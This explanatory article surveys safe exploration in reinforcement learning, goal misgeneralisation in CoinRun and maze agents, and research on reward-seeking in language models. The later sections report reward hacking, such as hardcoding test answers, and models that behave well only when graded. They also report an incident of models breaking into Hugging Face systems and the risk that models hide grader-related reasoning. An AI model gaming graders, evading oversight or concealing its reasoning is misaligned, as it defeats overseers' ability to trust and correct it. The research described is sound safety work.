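### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees need a safe starting point, such as a region, a policy or a set of policies. They also assume that the environment is smooth enough for data from one situation to help predict what happens in similar ones. The theory behind ActSafe, SOOPER and Vignola and colleagues' method assumes a known bound on how complicated the environment's response can be. A sharp edge, such as the top of a staircase, could break this assumption, because a robot can be safe at one point and fall if it moves a centimetre further.

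The uncertainty estimates must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the true environment lies within the estimated range with the stated probability. Gaussian processes provide this if the smoothness assumption is right. The neural networks in the camera and race-car experiments estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several models, but these models can all make the same mistake. The proof by Vignola and colleagues also requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. That number can be very large, and their experiments used far fewer. So although methods inspired by the theory have worked in experiments on complex robots, its guarantees do not fully apply to them.

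Even if every assumption holds, an agent may be unable to reach some safe regions. Suppose a strip of hazardous floor divides the point robot's arena in two. If the robot must never enter the strip, it cannot collect data on the far side, even if the far side is safe. The concentrability coefficient is then infinite for every policy that visits the far side, however long the robot explores.

Similar gaps can occur between behaviours. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal result only among policies that the agent could reach from its starting policies through small changes, with every policy along the way safe by some margin. For example, a vehicle that cannot stop or turn back might have to pass a block on one side. Gradually changing a policy that passes on the left into one that passes on the right would at some point produce a policy that hits the block. The agent might still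 discover the right-hand route if its model became accurate enough to predict it, but the guarantee does not cover this. Safe exploration can therefore leave an agent with many varied transitions that all come from a single behaviour.

### How many extra samples does safety cost?

A safety constraint slows data collection because the agent has to prove that a policy is safe before running it. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, calculate how much. Their agent explores without a reward, then has to find a policy within ε of the best for any reward function. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best known bound without a constraint is about HS²A/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a safety constraint during exploration, it becomes

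$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

The *safety margin* Δ is the difference between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. The *slack* κ is how far the expected cost of the agent's initial policy is below the limit. Costs and rewards both run from 0 to 1 per episode.

The claim of "nearly no additional" samples is about how the number of episodes grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. Once ε is small compared with κ, halving it roughly quadruples the number of episodes, with or without the constraint. But the other factors in the bound can be large. If Δ is 0.2, κ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is about 31 times the unconstrained one. It can grow further if the final policy must also satisfy a different constraint from the one used in exploration. These are upper limits, so the number of episodes actually needed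 may be lower.

ActSafe's bound on the number of episodes required, which applies to continuous states, grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. Since ActSafe needed only ten exploration episodes on the pendulum, such bounds are a poor guide to how much data a particular robot will need.

Huang, Yang and Liang's formula contains no infinite term for regions behind a hazard because their constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, which lets the agent mix a dangerous policy with a safe one. Suppose cost is the probability of a collision, the limit is 0.05, the safe policy has a cost of 0.01 and the dangerous one has a cost of 0.81. An agent that runs the dangerous policy in 5% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05, which meets the limit. It collects data from the dangerous policy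 one-twentieth as fast as an agent that always runs it, and it sometimes crashes. This way, the point robot could occasionally cross the hazardous strip and learn about the far side. If the designer forbids even one crossing, extra samples will not help the robot learn about that region.

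## Does training across varied environments make agents safer in new ones?

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger in its training environments may still run into the same danger in a new one. Training in more environments usually makes such accidents rarer, but it can also produce an agent that avoids obstacles well while heading to the wrong place. The outcome depends on what varies between environments.

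### Catastrophes in unfamiliar levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents could avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar layout. The first environments were 5 × 5 grids with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 if it ran out of time after 50 steps. In the harder version, it saw only the 3 × 3 area around it and had to uncover the rest by moving. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. The agents trained in simulation, so they could learn about lava by entering it.

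Ordinary DQN still entered the lava in some new grids, even after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- An *ensemble* averaged the value estimates of nine DQNs, each trained separately from different random weights. In one new grid with lava to the agent's left, one of the nine networks preferred to go left, but the average did not.
- A *blocking classifier* learned from the training data to predict whether an action would lead straight into lava. If the predicted probability was above a threshold, the agent tried its next-best action instead. If no action passed, the episode ended.

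Both methods significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, DQN solved fewer new grids with the classifier than without it, possibly because the classifier blocked harmless actions.

The results were less encouraging in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent moves from the left to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents reduced catastrophes slightly compared with using one when they had trained on 10 levels, and barely at all when they had trained on more.

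Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between action and harm explains the difference. In the grids, a dangerous action leads to lava one step later. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to save itself in mid-air. The rewards may also have contributed. The penalty for running out of time in CoinRun was 5, the same as for falling into lava, so the agent had no reason during training to prefer waiting to a risky jump.

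The ensemble was more useful for warning of falls. Kenton and colleagues used the average and standard deviation of the five value estimates to predict whether the agent was about to fall. Including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels, but helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step before the agent hits the lava would often come after it has jumped, too late for a person to intervene.

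### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can fail in a new environment because it lacks skill, as when it falls into lava, or because it uses its skills to pursue something other than the reward. The second kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

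A program generated a new layout for each training level. This variety taught the agents to cope with new obstacles, but in every layout, running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They also argue that goal misgeneralisation requires fairly varied training, because an agent that has only memorised a few sequences of actions would fail in a new level whatever its goal.

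Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. More training on the original levels could not have had this effect, because the coin never appeared elsewhere in those levels.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved. A simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in about 55.5%, so an agent that ignores the coin may still collect it by accident. The difference between the two scores may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards rather than any attraction to the coin.

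These figures also suggest that a small loss of reward was enough to change the agent's goal. If an agent that always runs right misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, then placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels reduces its total reward by less than 1%.

The agent needed more variation in a maze where it had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, because heading for the corner was a good start as long as the cheese was fairly near it. A few examples that clearly contradict a wrong goal may therefore be more useful than many that contradict it only slightly.

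In other experiments, agents learned different wrong goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually went for a yellow gem when it had to choose between the gem and a red line. Another agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests.

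The policy and the value function can also learn different wrong goals from the same data. In CoinRun, the policy learned to move right, while the value function learned to associate reward with a location. An agent's value estimates may therefore not reveal where its policy will go.

### Can varied levels make an agent easier to inspect?

Developers might detect some of these problems before deployment if they could see which objects a network recognises. A network's *features* are patterns in its internal activity, and a feature is interpretable if a person can tell what it responds to, such as a coin or a spinning saw. One hypothesis is that varied training makes features more interpretable, because a network can memorise a few levels, but to handle many it has to recognise objects wherever they appear.

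Researchers tested this by training CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two people then judged how consistently each agent's features picked out relevant objects. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. The other results, averaged over agents and judges, were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
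|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

With 100 training levels, the value function rose smoothly during an episode, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level took. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The judgements were noisy, with individual scores for the agents trained on 100 levels ranging from about 4% to 53%. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from the value estimates, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers regard the hypothesis as highly unproven.

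A separate test gave firmer evidence that the features affected behaviour. The researchers took a network trained on many levels and suppressed its feature for saws. The agent then failed because of saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its failures from other hazards hardly changed. The unedited agent failed because of saws in 32.2% of levels when they were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

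Training on randomly generated graphics did not noticeably improve one method of visualising the network's learned features, perhaps because the game requires little visual skill. Even a clear coin feature would not prove that an agent was seeking the coin. The coin was at the end of every level here too, so a network could recognise it and still choose its actions based on direction rather than the coin.

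### Reward-seeking

Varied training may also encourage a more general wrong goal, which researchers call *reward-seeking*: the agent works out what will earn reward and then does it. This can succeed in any environment, unlike running right, which works only if the reward is on the right. Reward-seeking requires an agent that can reason about how its behaviour will be scored, so the concern is mainly about language models.

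Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward seeking from *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through actions the designer did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could pass a coding test by writing the expected answers into its program. If the model refrains because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking. A simple game-playing agent hacks without seeking reward when it finds a loophole by trial and error.

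A competent reward-seeking agent behaves well when it expects accurate grading. Meinke worries that it will misbehave when it expects no grader, or one it can fool. If so, good performance across many supervised environments would be weak evidence of safety in an unsupervised one.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, uses a toy model to show how varied training could favour reward-seeking. In environment i, a language model's expected reward is

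$$R_i = p_i u_i + (1-p_i)v_i$$

Here p is the probability that the model uses reward-seeking reasoning in an attempt. The *reward-seeking skill* u is its expected reward when it does, and the *local skill* v is its expected reward when it does not. The difference u − v is the *skill gap*. The essay makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not.
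- Both skills can eventually earn the maximum reward, and each improves faster the more the model uses it.
- Improving one skill does not improve the other.
- The model trains on all environments in parallel, and learning in one can carry over to the others. Reward-seeking reasoning and the two skills may carry over to different degrees.

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more reward than the local skill. If reward-seeking starts out rare, however, the model uses its local skill in nearly every attempt. In a single environment, that skill may improve enough to earn as much before reward-seeking becomes common, and training then no longer favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can still become common if it starts with a large enough advantage or if the model gets better at it fast enough.

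Training in more environments favours reward-seeking over skills specific to one environment if reward-seeking carries over between environments and those skills do not. Training in each environment then makes reward-seeking more likely in all the others, while each specific skill improves only through training in its own environment.

A simplified version of the model shows how rarity and diversity interact. Suppose p is a sigmoid function of an adjustable number x, so that increasing x makes reward-seeking more likely. The slope of the expected reward with respect to x is

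$$\frac{dR}{dx} = p(1-p)(u-v)$$

When p is small, making reward-seeking ten times rarer reduces this slope about tenfold. Suppose the skill gap stays at 0.5 until the local skill catches up after 100 units of training, and x increases at a rate equal to the slope. If reward-seeking begins in one attempt in 1,000, it needs about 20 times the push that one environment supplies to become common before the local skill catches up. If each additional environment adds a fifth of that single-environment push, about 100 environments are needed. If reward-seeking begins in one attempt in 10,000, about 1,000 environments are needed.

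*Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the *critical diversity*. In the full model, reducing the starting probability of reward-seeking by a given factor raises the critical diversity by a roughly constant factor. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and similarity. The essay rescaled these simulations to make them comparable, so they do not predict how many environments a real model would need.

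The result depends on which behaviours transfer best. If ordinary skills transferred better than reward-seeking, training in more environments could favour those skills instead. A commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. Another objects that the toy model ignores the effort of reasoning about reward, which an agent might do better to put into the task. Varied training could also strengthen a general habit of doing what the user asked, but the toy model has no separate category for that habit.

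### The prediction at fixed compute

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts that if adding environments does not increase total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

The toy model helps explain why. If 100 environments share a fixed amount of training, each local skill gets a hundredth of the practice it would get in a single environment. With the one-fifth transfer from the earlier example, the reward-seeking habit still gets about a fifth of the practice it would get in a single environment. Both develop more slowly, but the local skill slows down about 20 times as much.

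Van der Weij and colleagues' *Trait Selection Decomposition* framework measures the training pressures that make a model's traits (tendencies in its behaviour or reasoning) more or less common. They tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups and models, so it has more empirical support than the toy model. But describing how traits spread does not establish that varied training will make a particular model seek reward.

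### Measurements in language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking directly in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained each version on synthetic documents describing a conflict between what its grader would reward and what its users or developers wanted. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader would reward.

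This is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the versions differed in how long they had trained, not in how many environments they had trained on. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not reproduce the result when trying the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show whether o3's training was more varied or whether that mattered.

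Researchers also disagree about how common reward-seeking is. Meinke thinks current models are broadly reward-seeking and cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could do equally well in training, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise.

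Good behaviour can also carry over to situations not used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations in fields including medicine, education and law, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up a small share of the training data. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*.

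In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. Both studies show that training on good conduct can transfer, but comparing a model with and without such training does not show how much the variety of the conversations contributed.

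To test the diversity hypothesis directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computation, and then measure reward-seeking in unfamiliar ones. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment. Researchers would first make reward-seeking common enough to study, then train on subsets of the environments and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting level when the subset is larger. They would also measure how well reward-seeking and local skills transfer, because the prediction depends on the difference between the two.

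### Which kinds of variety help?

More examples can rule out a wrong goal only if that goal would lose reward in some of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer prefers cheap daytime flights but cares most about avoiding stops. In both training examples, the customer chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. An assistant could match these choices while wrongly concluding that the customer likes expensive night flights. More choices decided by the number of stops would not correct this mistake, but a choice between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight would.

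The same test applies to reinforcement learning:

| Variety added to training | Wrong goal | Does the wrong goal lose reward? |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts, with the coin always at the end | Running right | No |
| Coins in random places | Running right | Yes |
| New tasks with accurate graders | Seeking reward | No |
| New tasks with graders the model can fool | Seeking reward | No, and it may earn more than the intended behaviour |

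Developers can therefore correct a goal such as running right by finding the features that always accompany reward and varying them separately from it. They have to know which features to vary, and a complex task may have many. No choice of environments can separate reward-seeking from reward this way, because a capable reward-seeker adapts to whatever each environment rewards.

More accurate grading would still help by removing the extra reward for fooling the grader. In the toy model, this could shrink the skill gap that drives reward-seeking, but it would not penalise reward-seeking reasoning in a model that already does it. One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests rewarding reasoning that stays on the task. That might work, but it could also teach a model to keep thoughts about its grader out of its visible reasoning.

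*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* notes that training environments constrain a model's actions more tightly than its motivations. It proposes influencing the motivations directly, so that a model could keep good values even when some environments reward bad behaviour.
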